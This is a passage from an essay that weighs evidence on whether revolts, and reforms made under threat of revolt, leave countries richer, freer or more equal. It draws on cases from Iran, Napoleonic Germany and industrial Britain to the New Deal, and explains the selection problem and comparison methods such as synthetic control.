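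Evo Morales's party won a free election in 2020, then lost power in 2025, when Bolivians elected Rodrigo Paz, a centrist. Orbán's defeat in Hungary in April 2026 was more surprising, because he had had 16 years to rewrite the electoral law and bring most of the media under friendly owners. Péter Magyar's opposition party won more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution that Orbán had written. Weyland had counted Hungary among the six democracies that populists destroyed. Some of that damage now looks reversible, although an opposition that needs a landslide to win isn't competing on fair terms.

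Recent evidence from other countries is mixed. In September 2025, Brazil's supreme court convicted Jair Bolsonaro, a populist who lost the 2022 election, of plotting a coup to stay in power. In March 2025, Turkish authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's mayor and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's strongest rival, as his party was about to nominate him for president.

Opinions differ most sharply about the United States. Weyland judged in 2020 that Trump was very unlikely to end democracy there, because the constitution is hard to change and Trump had neither a severe crisis to solve nor a windfall to spend. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt report that in February 2025, less than a month into Trump's second term, the head of the Polity project announced that it had cut the country's score from 8 to 0. Such a quick downgrade reflects alarm at how the president was using his powers more than any change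 in the written rules. The conditions in Weyland's theory were still absent when Trump returned to office, so a lasting loss of democracy in the United States would be strong evidence against the theory.

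## Did the revolt make things worse, or the conditions that caused it?

The Philippine economy shrank by about 7 per cent in both 1984 and 1985. An unarmed uprising removed Ferdinand Marcos in February 1986, and the economy grew that year. Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13 per cent in 1998, the year protests and riots drove out President Suharto, but its slump began with the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which helped bring him down. Comparing incomes just before and just after each uprising therefore doesn't reliably show that the Philippine one made people richer or that the Indonesian one made them poorer.

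### Countries that were already in trouble

Countries that have revolts had worse prospects to begin with, which statisticians call a selection problem. *Income Growth and Revolutions*, a study of 150 countries from 1919 to 2003, found that slow short-term growth makes both attempted and successful revolutions more likely, and Beissinger found that urban uprisings mostly happen under corrupt and repressive rulers. Such a country may well become poorer or less free even without a revolt.

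Suppose there are 200 countries. Half have bad governments and shrinking economies, and the other half have better governments and growing economies. Ten years later, a researcher checks which have become less free.

| | Had a revolt | Of these, less free | Had no revolt | Of these, less free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad government, shrinking economy | 40 | 24 (60%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| Better government, growing economy | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
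| All countries | 50 | 26 (52%) | 150 | 54 (36%) |

In this example, revolts made no difference to whether a country became less free. Among countries with bad governments, 60 per cent became less free whether or not they had a revolt, and among the better-run countries 20 per cent did either way. Overall, 52 per cent of the countries that had a revolt became less free, compared with 36 per cent of the others, but only because 40 of the 50 revolts took place under bad governments.

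Revolts can even look harmful when they help. If only 20 of those 40 countries had become less free, instead of 24, the total for countries with revolts would be 22 out of 50, or 44 per cent. That is still higher than the 36 per cent for countries without revolts.

Selection can also make a revolt look more beneficial than it was. Most slumps end after a few years no matter who is in power, so a government that takes over at the bottom of one usually presides over a recovery. Corazon Aquino, who succeeded Marcos, probably benefited from this.

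### How researchers build the missing comparison

Matching is the simplest remedy. For each country that had a revolt, the researcher looks for countries that had none but were similar beforehand. In the table, this means comparing countries within a row and ignoring the totals at the bottom. Economic shocks are common and revolts are rare, so there are usually several badly run countries that had a slump but no revolt available for comparison.

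Researchers often add a second step and compare changes rather than levels, as Bethke and Pinckney did with new democracies. This technique, called difference in differences, assumes that the two countries would have changed in parallel without the revolt. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the countries changed in parallel in the years before the revolt.

Sometimes no single country is a good match. In 1977, for instance, no other state had Iran's combination of oil, population and income. Researchers can then combine several countries into an artificial match, a method called synthetic control. Funke and his co-authors used it to study countries with populist leaders.

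Farzanegan and Kadivar (2023), in *The effect of Islamic revolution and war on income inequality in Iran*, set out two conditions for the method. The event must not affect the outcome before it happens. If rich families see a revolution coming and move their money abroad a year early, the economy is already damaged when the comparison starts, and the twin will copy some of that damage. The countries in the blend must also not have had a similar upheaval.

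### Growth after revolts that won and revolts that lost

Beissinger compared growth in income per person after revolutions with growth in matched countries, treating successful and failed revolutions separately. *Short-Term Shocks, Long-Term Shifts* (Ustyuzhanin and Fain, 2025) summarises his findings. Income per person fell steeply after social revolutions, whether they succeeded or failed. The damage was much milder after unarmed urban uprisings. Countries where such an uprising succeeded grew more slowly than countries without one. Where it failed, the economy grew, and in some countries foreign investment jumped after the government suppressed the movement.

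Failed revolts are a useful comparison because their participants had similar grievances and caused similar disruption. If social revolutions damaged the economy mainly through what the revolutionaries did in office, failed revolts should have done much less damage. Steep losses followed both, so the fighting itself probably did much of the harm.

The gap between successful and failed unarmed uprisings is harder to interpret. Success may hurt the economy, because investors wait when a new coalition is quarrelsome. But the governments that survive uprisings may also have had healthier finances to begin with. During the Arab Spring, Saudi Arabia gave its civil servants two months' extra salary and spent heavily on infrastructure. Few governments in a slump could have afforded that, so part of the gap may predate the protests.

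Ustyuzhanin and Fain also made their own estimates of how unarmed campaigns to change a regime affected income per person between 1950 and 2022. They matched each country with others that had been similar over the previous five years in schooling, child mortality, oil production, population, type of regime and how long the regime had lasted. They then tracked income per person for ten years from the start of the campaign.

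| Unarmed campaigns | Income per person after ten years, relative to matched countries |
|---|---|
| All | 9% lower |
| Fully successful | 10% lower |
| Failed or only partly successful | 5% lower, but could be chance |
| Followed by a move to democracy within two years | 1% higher, but could be chance |

The true loss across all campaigns could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 20 per cent. The gap between successful and failed campaigns is too small to rely on. Ustyuzhanin and Fain left out countries that had one campaign soon after another, such as Egypt after 2011. When they put these back in, the economic effects looked somewhat better.

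Their result for campaigns that led to democracy illustrates the selection problem. In the raw data, these countries fell further behind the rest of the world than any other group in the table. After matching, the loss disappeared, which suggests that they would have fallen behind anyway.

Democracy may not have repaired the damage, though. Ustyuzhanin and Fain sorted the campaigns by whether democracy followed, and a country whose economy is holding up may find it easier to become a democracy. Good economic luck could therefore explain both the democracy and the stronger economy. The group that became democracies is also small. Within two years, 40 of the 148 fully successful campaigns led to democracy, as did 14 of the 191 others.

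Serbia is an example of how a democratic revolution could help an economy. Its Polity score rose from −6 in 2000 to 7 in 2001, after crowds forced out Slobodan Milošević, and its economy then grew by about 5 per cent a year until the financial crisis of 2008. Much of this growth came from the end of Serbia's isolation, as sanctions were lifted, trade with Europe resumed and foreign aid arrived. Most revolutions do not have the benefit of ending sanctions.

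Matta, Bleaney and Appleton (2021), in *The Economic Impact of Political Instability and Mass Civil Protest*, estimated larger losses. They compared each country that had a regime crisis (a coup, a major constitutional change or a major government crisis) between 1970 and 2011 with an artificial twin, leaving out crises that coincided with a war or a natural disaster. In the 32 crises with mass protest for which they found a good twin, output per person was 4.3 per cent lower than the twin's in the first year and 13.5 per cent lower five years later, though only 19 countries had data for that long. In eight crises without mass protest, output dipped by about 1 per cent and then recovered.

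Losses varied widely around these averages. Kyrgyzstan made up its loss within four years, and Thailand lost almost nothing. Iran had no detectable loss between its failed protests of 2009 and the arrival of new sanctions in 2012. Some of the largest estimated losses were in the Philippines (27 per cent on average over the next five years), Indonesia (21 per cent) and Greece (20 per cent).

All three had a financial crisis as well as a political one. An artificial twin adjusts for shocks that hit every country in the same way, but not for a crash that hits one country especially hard. The Indonesian estimate therefore probably includes the cost of the Asian financial crisis, and the Greek one the cost of its debt crisis. Matta and colleagues suggest that mass protest may be a symptom of a deeper crisis rather than the cause of the loss. For revolts that follow an economic shock, these figures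 are probably closer to an upper limit on the revolt's cost than to a best guess.

An unarmed uprising probably does some harm to incomes over five to ten years, although nobody has measured it precisely. It may not leave people worse off overall, because political freedom often increases. In Bethke and Pinckney's matched comparisons, described earlier, democracies that began with an unarmed campaign were freer.

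### Iran without the revolution

Iran is a difficult test for these methods because Iraq invaded in September 1980, only 19 months after the monarchy fell. *The Economic Cost of the Islamic Revolution and War for Iran* (Farzanegan, 2022) estimates what Iranians would have earned without the revolution or the war, using an artificial twin built from Middle Eastern and oil-exporting countries. Farzanegan explains in Bourse & Bazaar's *What Were the Economic Costs of the Islamic Revolution* (2020) that the twin was 56 per cent Tunisia, 16 per cent Venezuela, 13 per cent Saudi Arabia and 12 per cent Oman, with a small share from Algeria. It tracked Iran's income closely from 1970 to 1977.

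Between 1978 and 1988 the average Iranian lost about $3,150 a year in 2010 prices, or 40 per cent of what they would otherwise have earned. The annual loss was smallest in 1978, at $1,572, and peaked in 1981 at $5,135.

Farzanegan estimated the effect of the revolution and the war together, but the revolution clearly did some of the damage. His yearly figures include a loss in 1978, before the war and before Khomeini took power, which came from the strikes and unrest that brought the Shah down. Iran's oil output then fell from more than 5 million barrels a day in 1978 to about 3 million in 1979, still before the invasion, partly because the new government chose to produce less.

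The average cost of other wars gives a very rough idea of how much of the loss the war caused. *The Economic Costs of Civil War* (Costalli, Moretti and Pischedda, 2014), which also used artificial twins, found that civil wars in 20 countries reduced income per person by 17.5 per cent a year on average. If Iran's war cost about the same, more than half of the 40 per cent loss would be left to attribute to the revolution. But Iraq's invasion may have cost much more than an average civil war, because Iraq wrecked the refinery at Abadan, one of the largest in the world, and bombed Iranian cities.

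It is also unclear whether the war should count as separate from the revolution. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, signed a border agreement with the Shah, whose army was much stronger than his own. He renounced it in September 1980, after the revolutionaries had purged that army and fallen out with its American suppliers. Farzanegan and Kadivar note that revolutions often overlap with wars because they change the balance of threats in a region. If Saddam would not have dared to attack the Shah, at least some of the war's damage should be attributed to the revolution, although Saddam still bears the blame for invading. Iran had driven the Iraqis out of most of its territory by mid-1982, but Khomeini chose to fight for another six years, and the damage from those years is easier to blame on the successor regime.

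The Iranian revolution also affected the countries that make up the twin. It caused a jump in world oil prices, and oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Oman account for more than two-fifths of the twin. In 1980 Saudi Arabia was pumping more oil to replace Iran's and spending the proceeds. Without the revolution it would have had less to spend, so the twin was probably too rich around 1981, when the measured gap was widest. The effect may have reversed later in the decade, as oil prices fell.

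The evidence on life expectancy is similar to the evidence on income. The Economic Research Forum (2023) reports an estimate, also from an artificial twin, that life expectancy in Iran would have been about five years higher on average between 1978 and 1988 without the revolution and the war.

Iranians did become more equal, however. Farzanegan and Kadivar found that Iran's Gini index averaged about 9 points below its twin's between 1979 and 1988. The result is statistically clear from 1981 onwards, and a second source of inequality data also showed a large fall. The twin in this comparison was a blend of Kenya (64 per cent), Chile, Singapore and Turkey. It closely matched Iran's inequality before the revolution, but by their figures its average income was less than a fifth of Iran's. They argue that a close match on inequality matters more than a match on everything else, which is a standard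 view among users of the method. Even so, a blend that is mostly Kenya may be a poor comparison for an oil state.

Most of the change came from losses at the top. The new government seized factories from people with links to the monarchy, revolutionary courts executed some business owners, and many others fled. The number of doctors in Iran fell from more than 16,000 in 1976 to fewer than 10,000 in 1982. The poor gained less than the revolutionaries had promised. Villages got better literacy teaching, piped water and electricity, but absolute poverty rose after 1984, when oil prices fell, and home ownership declined.

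Iran almost certainly had lower income and life expectancy in 1988 than it would have had without the revolution and the war. It was more equal, mainly because many of the richest people had lost their money or left.

### Revolts that begin with an economic crisis

A revolt set off by an economic slump might end differently from one set off by a stolen election. After a slump, the new government inherits an empty treasury and soon has to disappoint its supporters. But the old rulers leave with less money and public respect, so they may be less able to protect themselves or plan a return.

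Few of the large data sets can be used to test this, because most record what a revolt demanded and how it ended, not what set it off. Beissinger told Laczó that a significant number of unarmed urban uprisings, though not all, grew out of economic crises, but he gave no separate results for the two groups. Classifying a revolt's cause is also difficult. Tarrow points out that Tunisia's revolution began with economic demands in the poor interior and became a political uprising only as it approached the capital. A researcher would record the cause as a demand for jobs if they looked at the protests of December 2010, but as opposition to the president if they looked at the crowds in Tunis four weeks later.

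*The Political Economy of Democratic Transitions* (1995), by the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, comes closest to an answer. It compares dictatorships that gave way to democracy during an economic crisis, such as those in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Peru, the Philippines and Uruguay, with those that did so in better times, such as those in Chile, South Korea, Thailand and Turkey. Haggard and Kaufman found that rulers who left during a crisis had less control over the terms of the transition.

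Argentina's generals gave up power in 1983 after a debt crisis and defeat in the Falklands War, and within two years a civilian court had convicted several of the junta's leaders. Chile's economy was growing fast when Augusto Pinochet handed over the presidency in 1990, and he stayed on as head of the army for eight more years under a constitution his own government had written. But Argentina's first elected president after the junta inherited the economic crisis and left office five months early, in 1989, during hyperinflation.

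Democracy survived in most countries in both groups, including Argentina. Peru's democracy fell to Fujimori in 1992, 12 years after a transition during a crisis. Thailand's army seized power in 1991, only a few years after a transition in good times. With one early collapse in each group, and so few countries, there is no sign that crisis made democracy less stable. Most of these were also negotiated transitions, in which protest was only part of the pressure.

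Haggard and Kaufman later looked at more countries and asked how often conflict over who gets what drove the change. For *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), they read the history of each move to or from democracy between 1980 and 2000. Conflict over distribution helped drive just over half of the moves to democracy, but fewer than a third of the collapses of democracy came from a conflict between elites and the mass of the population.

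This counts against the common fear that a democracy born from economic anger will frighten the rich into supporting a coup. That does happen, but most democratic collapses had other causes, such as a split within the elite or an ambitious army.

*Dictators and Democrats* (2016) covers 78 transitions to democracy and 25 collapses since 1980. It concludes that democracies that grew out of mass mobilisation may put more checks on their leaders than those negotiated by elites. It attributes the collapses mainly to weak institutions. So the protests themselves seem to matter less for stability than the condition of the courts, parties and army afterwards.

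None of this fully answers the question. Haggard and Kaufman studied only countries that became democracies, so their 78 cases exclude any revolt over bread that produced a new dictatorship. Conflict over distribution can also occur without an economic shock, as when workers strike for a bigger share during a boom. The work by Houle, Kayser and Xiang described earlier suggests that a shock helps to predict whether a dictatorship falls but not what replaces it. These studies give no good reason to think that revolts after economic shocks end much worse than other revolts, but they are too indirect to rule it out.

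### When to take the verdict

Someone who judged a democratic uprising after five years could easily reach the opposite conclusion from someone who judged it after 25. In Matta and colleagues' data, the average loss was still growing five years after the crisis. Ustyuzhanin and Fain found that the loss after successful campaigns was no longer statistically clear by the end of ten years. They also cite an estimate that countries that become democracies are about 20 per cent richer after 25 years than they would have been as dictatorships. These figures come from different sets of countries.

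The French Revolution provides evidence over a much longer period. French armies invaded large parts of Germany from the 1790s. In the areas they occupied, the French removed the legal privileges of nobles, clergy, guilds and the families who ran the towns, and established equality before the law. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009) studied the economic effects of these reforms in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*.

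The case helps with the selection problem because the Germans in these areas didn't choose the reforms. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the French picked territory for military reasons, not for its economic prospects. They could therefore compare occupied and unoccupied parts of Germany. Reliable income figures don't exist for so many small states from that period, so to measure prosperity they used the share of people living in towns, which usually rises as a country gets richer.

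"The Consequences of Radical Reform: The French Revolution" found that the German areas the French had occupied and reformed grew faster, but mostly after 1850, 35 years after Napoleon's fall. The occupation itself had brought taxes, requisitions and conscription, and thousands of Germans died in Napoleon's invasion of Russia. In 1812, people in these areas would have concluded that the revolution had made them poorer and led to their sons' deaths.

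Some historians doubt that French reforms caused the growth. In *The French Revolution and German Industrialization* (2016), Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley argue that the study got important dates and details of the reforms wrong, and that German states were changing for their own reasons. Coal could also explain the growth. The Ruhr, part of which the French had controlled, had some of the best coal deposits in Europe, and railways and steelworks made them far more valuable after 1850. If coal is why the region grew, the timing of that growth is not evidence that the reforms had a slow benefit.

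Later work supports the original finding to some extent. Using county records from Imperial Germany, Alexander Donges, Jean-Marie Meier and Rui Silva found more than twice as many patents per person in the counties with the longest French occupation as in unoccupied ones. But patents tend to cluster around heavy industry, so coal remains a possible explanation. Prussia also abolished serfdom and loosened its guilds after losing to Napoleon in 1806, including in places the French never governed. If fear of France caused those reforms, the unoccupied areas benefited from the revolution too, and comparing the two groups understates its effect.

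The German evidence shows more about the effects of reform than about the effects of revolt. A foreign army imposed the new laws, and Prussia, which took over the Rhineland in 1815, left most of them in place there. By then the revolutionaries in Paris had long been out of power, and the wars that carried their laws across the Rhine had killed several million people. A country might get the same benefits by adopting the same laws without such wars.

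The long delay is also a problem for the methods described above. An artificial twin is most believable for about a decade, because after that too many other things happen to the real country and to the ones in the blend. Farzanegan and Kadivar ended their comparison in 1988 for this reason, since the next Iranian government changed economic policy. If the main benefits of a revolution take half a century to arrive, studies of this kind will measure the harm and miss the benefits. People may also wait a very long time to find out that the benefits will never arrive. A Cologne craftsman who was 30 when the French abolished his guild, for example, would have been about 80 in 1850.

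## Upheavals that ended in reform without overthrow

Prussia began to abolish serfdom after Napoleon defeated it, and its king kept his throne. Catalogues of revolutions and fallen regimes leave out cases like this, in which frightened rulers made reforms before anyone removed them. Chenoweth's list, for example, includes only campaigns that aimed at more than reform, so it would omit a movement that won workers the vote and left the government in place. A forecast that relies on such lists misses some of the best outcomes of an economic shock.

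### Why rulers would give away the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites gave poor people the vote to avoid revolution, even though poor voters could use it to tax them. They think the poor distrust promises of money because the payments may stop once the threat of revolt passes, while the vote is harder to take back. In their account, the elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it extends the vote if money alone won't keep the peace.

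How much the offer of money is worth depends on how often the threat returns. Let y be a poor worker's yearly income without help, t the most that taxes on the rich could add to it, and q the chance that the poor can threaten a revolution in any given year. Workers value each year's income at a fraction β of the previous year's. Expressed as a steady yearly income, the two offers are worth:

payments while the threat lasts = y + t × [1 − β(1 − q)]

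the vote = y + t

Suppose y is 10, t is 4, β is 0.9, and a revolution would give each worker 13 a year. The vote is worth 14 a year, so workers who get it don't revolt. If the threat of revolution returns in one year out of five, the payments are worth only 11.1, and the elite has to extend the vote. If it returns in four years out of five, the payments are worth 13.3, which is enough to prevent a revolution.

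Oddly, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a strong, permanently organised workers' movement makes extending the vote less likely, because it can enforce promises of money by itself. They think this explains Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party. The German government introduced health insurance and pensions in the 1880s, but parliament could not choose the ministers until Germany was losing the First World War.

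Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote away again, but France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, and in 1850 its parliament took it from 2.8 million of them. The article also leaves out the option of using soldiers to suppress unrest, which they added in their later work. There may be other reasons why the vote was extended. The elite may have come to believe in wider voting, rival parties may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for change. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these played a part, but think the threat of revolution mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Treisman's finding that deliberate choices by the old elite explain at most a third of democratisations suggests that their account doesn't fit most countries.

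### The weavers

Britain's industrial revolution is a useful test because the economic shock came from new technology. Spinning machines spread from the 1770s and made yarn cheap, and for about 20 years the people who wove it into cloth at home on handlooms earned good money. Then factories began to use power looms. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, bring together the wage and employment records (d stands for old pence, 240 to the pound):

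| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver's weekly pay | 240d | 99d | 75d |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | about 240,000 |
| Number of power looms | very few | 14,150 | 100,000 |

Cotton factory workers earned about 120d throughout the first period, so weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning less. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds about two decades later.

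More than half of the fall in weavers' pay came before there were many power looms, so the looms can't be the only cause. Overcrowding must also have played a part, because weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the number of weavers rose by 56,000 while their pay was collapsing. The looms probably better explain why pay never recovered.

MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) considers why weavers stayed in such a badly paid trade. Many disliked the long hours and close supervision in the factories, and for the first 20 years of the century the factories had too few jobs for them anyway. Lancashire, where many weavers lived, had no other booming industry. Real wages across the British economy were roughly flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s, while factory owners made large profits.

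### Machine-breakers and soldiers

For the first two decades the government mostly answered protest with force. From 1811 the Luddites, textile workers who claimed to follow a mythical "General Ludd", smashed knitting frames in Nottinghamshire, cloth-finishing machines in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808 to fight Napoleon's army. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

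Weavers also petitioned Parliament about their pay. When that failed, they increasingly demanded the right to elect its members, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. In August 1819 cavalry charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 at a reform meeting in Manchester. Up to 18 people died in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, and the government became more repressive in the short term.

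The next large wave of unrest came from farm workers. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the job of five. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy these machines, and the revolt spread to 45 counties. It became known as the Swing riots, after the "Captain Swing" whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers.

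In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They identified parishes with the machines from old newspaper advertisements and farm surveys. About 26 per cent of these parishes had a riot, compared with 14 per cent of the others. Because farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, the researchers also used differences in soil, which were unrelated to local politics. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and the share of heavy clay in a parish helps to predict how much wheat its farmers grew. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots.

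The soil method estimates about six extra riots for each machine, which is suspiciously large when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The advertisements must have missed many machines, which would exaggerate the effect of each recorded one, and wheat-growing areas may have had more riots for other reasons. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Riots were also less common near industrial towns, where labourers could look for other work, and the machines had a larger effect where landowners had enclosed the common land.

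The army put down the riots. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, though only 19 were executed, and transported hundreds more to Australia. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier working-paper version of the study, reported that farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards, but that finding is not in the abstract of the published article.

### The Reform Act of 1832

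The government that crushed the riots also changed the electoral system. At most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, under rules that had hardly changed in two centuries. Manchester had no member of Parliament, while Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. Charles Grey became prime minister in November 1830. He led the Whigs, the more reform-minded of the two main factions, and told the House of Lords that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

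His bill took seats from tiny boroughs and gave them to industrial towns and the counties, and it extended the vote to better-off householders and tenant farmers. In March 1831 it passed its main vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Grey wanted a safer majority, so he asked the king for an election. The election became in effect a referendum on reform, and the Whigs and their radical allies went from 43 to 57 per cent of English seats.

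Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used the Swing riots to test whether fear had led voters to support reform. Most of the riots took place between the 1830 and 1831 elections, so Aidt and Franck could compare the results before and after. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each extra riot nearby raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by about 0.47 percentage points, allowing for how it had voted before. Riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference, and the number of riots didn't predict the result of the 1830 election, held before most of them.

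Aidt and Franck say that the riots account for about half of the swing. But the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points each, they would explain only about a third of the swing. Their other methods, one of which used walking time from the Kent village where the riots began, gave effects two to five times as large. The riots seem to have helped the reformers win, though it's hard to say by how much.

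A second study suggests that fear mattered less. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared how MPs from different places voted in the one-vote victory of March 1831. Violence in towns influenced MPs somewhat, but rural riots did not, and petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more than violence. Some MPs also voted for the bill because their counties would gain seats. The two results are compatible because most MPs lived away from their constituencies, while voters in a small market town could see the haystacks burning.

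The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. When Grey resigned in May 1832, protests in the industrial towns helped persuade the king to bring him back and to promise to create enough new lords to pass the bill. It became law in June.

The Act doesn't fit Acemoglu and Robinson's model very well, though. It raised the electorate only to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population, and the farm labourers who had rioted got no vote. In the model, extending the vote works as a promise to the poor only if it lets them outvote the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform. Grey's government seems to have had the simpler aim of winning over the middle class so that the workers would have no powerful allies.

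Parliament's next reforms had mixed effects on the poor. It restricted child labour in textile factories in 1833, and in 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept bread expensive. But in 1834 it passed a new Poor Law, under which people who asked for help were supposed to enter a harsh workhouse. Many of the labourers who had rioted in 1830 could therefore claim less support under the reformed Parliament than under the old one.

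### Chartism and the long wait for relief

Working people responded with Chartism, a mass movement named after the People's Charter of 1838, which demanded the vote for all men, a secret ballot and four other changes. Parliament rejected enormous Chartist petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, the second of which had more than three million signatures. In November 1839 soldiers killed about 20 people when several thousand armed Chartists marched on Newport in Wales.

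In 1848 revolutions broke out in France and many German states. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Dutch king said he had turned from a conservative into a liberal within a day. The British government made no concessions and filled London with troops and special constables.

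Chartism had faded before its main demand began to become law. In 1867, after a business slump and a riot in London's Hyde Park, a Conservative government gave the vote to many working men in the towns, raising the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Acemoglu and Robinson count this as another case of reform under threat. But the riot was a much smaller threat than Chartism had been, and the Conservatives were also competing with the Liberals for credit for the reform. Many farm labourers got the vote in 1884, and all adult men had it by 1918.

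Higher wages came before the vote, but they still took a long time. Acemoglu and Johnson date the start of a general rise in real wages to the 1830s, and think most workers shared in the growth only after about 1850, as railways and new industries created jobs. Handloom weavers did not benefit as weavers, because their trade died out. Britain avoided a revolution and its people were freer in 1870 than in 1810, but most of those who lost their living to the machines died before they could benefit from the reforms.

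The reforms may also have depended on conditions that no longer hold. At a discussion reported in the Fairness Foundation's *Peter Turchin on End Times* (2024), the writer Mary Harrington argued that workers won these concessions because the economy needed their labour. If she is right, pressure from workers may no longer work once employers can replace that labour.

### The New Deal

The New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform after the 1929 crash, came much faster. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed when he took office in March 1933, and within three years the country had unemployment insurance, old-age pensions and a legal right to join a union. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a 2026 essay on how voters may react to AI, argues that Roosevelt's advisers designed the programme under pressure from Huey Long, the Townsend movement and the sit-down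 strikes. It adds that the rich had also lost heavily in the crash, which made the deal easier.

The timing supports part of this. Long, a senator from Louisiana, wanted to cap large fortunes and guarantee every family an income, and his clubs claimed millions of members. Francis Townsend, a retired doctor, proposed paying 200 dollars a month to everyone over 60. In 1935 a secret Democratic poll suggested that Long could take several million votes as a third-party presidential candidate. That summer Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act, which created old-age pensions, and backed higher taxes on the largest incomes. An assassin shot Long in September.

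Most of the sit-down strikes, in which workers occupied their factories, came in 1936 and 1937, too late to have caused the laws of 1935. The big strikes of 1934 in Minneapolis, Toledo and San Francisco are more plausible causes, but political scientists still disagree about how much they mattered. Michael Goldfield credited the strikers and their radical leaders with the law on unions. Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold pointed instead to the Democrats' large gains in the 1934 elections and to the failure of an earlier labour policy.

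Either way, Roosevelt had more reason to fear losing votes than being overthrown. The New Deal is therefore better evidence about how a democracy handles a populist challenge than about Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which starts from a society where the poor cannot vote. Roosevelt adopted milder versions of some of the populists' demands, and the constitution survived. The settlement was incomplete, however, because the Social Security Act at first excluded farm and domestic workers, and with them most Black workers in the South.

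### How often do crises end this way?

Peter Turchin and his collaborators have tried to tally the outcomes of past crises. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of 168 crises, from prehistory to the industrial age, that records whether each involved outcomes such as civil war, epidemics or constitutional reform. These outcomes were largely unpredictable and unrelated to each other, so the researchers conclude there is no typical crisis.

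Jehn, in *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis*, summarises some of the figures:

| Crises in the database | Share |
|---|---|
| Ended in some kind of civil war | about 50% |
| Ended in some kind of collapse | about 5% |
| Reform followed, where there was a revolution | 65% |
| Reform followed, where there was no revolution | 23% |

SUERF's *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, by members of the same team, sounds gloomier. It reports that the vast majority of more than 150 crises led to huge loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or collapse. Both descriptions can be right, because the second includes any crisis that led to at least one of these disasters.

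"Reform" here means only that rulers or their successors changed institutions, not that people ended up freer or richer. New rulers who have just seized power almost have to write new rules, good or bad, so the gap between 65 and 23 per cent could encourage revolutionaries more than it should.

In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) examined four societies that showed early signs of a major crisis but escaped the worst of it: the early Roman Republic, England in the first half of the nineteenth century, Russia under Tsar Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era around 1900. They call such escapes rare, but they don't say that these four, about 2 per cent of 168 cases, were the only ones. The true share of escapes is probably higher, because a ruler who gives way early enough may leave no crisis for historians to record.

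Wise choices and outside conditions both helped. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Turchin works, Rome and England could send part of their populations abroad, which eased the pressure at home. Foreign threats also gave their elites a reason to keep the support of ordinary people. Hoyer and colleagues add that some of these governments also relied on colonial rule and violence against protesters, as Britain's record in these years confirms.

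Russia shows that a regime that reforms to avoid overthrow can still fall later. Alexander II told his nobles in 1856 that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for the serfs to abolish it from below, and he freed them in 1861. The former serfs had to pay for their land for decades. Revolutionaries killed Alexander in 1881, his son reversed some of the reforms, and the dynasty fell in 1917.

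Concessions can also encourage a revolt. In the summer of 1978 the Shah of Iran appointed a more conciliatory prime minister, who loosened censorship and closed casinos to please the clergy. The protests grew, and the Shah left Iran within five months. Historians tend to call a concession wise if the ruler kept power and weak if he lost it, so a list of successful reforms can't show how often reform works.

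### Does inequality fall without violence?

Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017) surveys inequality from the Stone Age to the present and concludes that large falls almost always came from mass-mobilisation war, social revolution, state collapse or deadly plague. The Black Death killed so many English workers that wages rose sharply for the survivors. In Japan, the share of income going to the richest 1 per cent fell from about a fifth in 1938 to less than a tenth in 1945, as the government controlled prices and profits and American bombers destroyed factories. Scheidel found that none of land reform, economic crises, education or democracy reliably had a comparable effect without violence.

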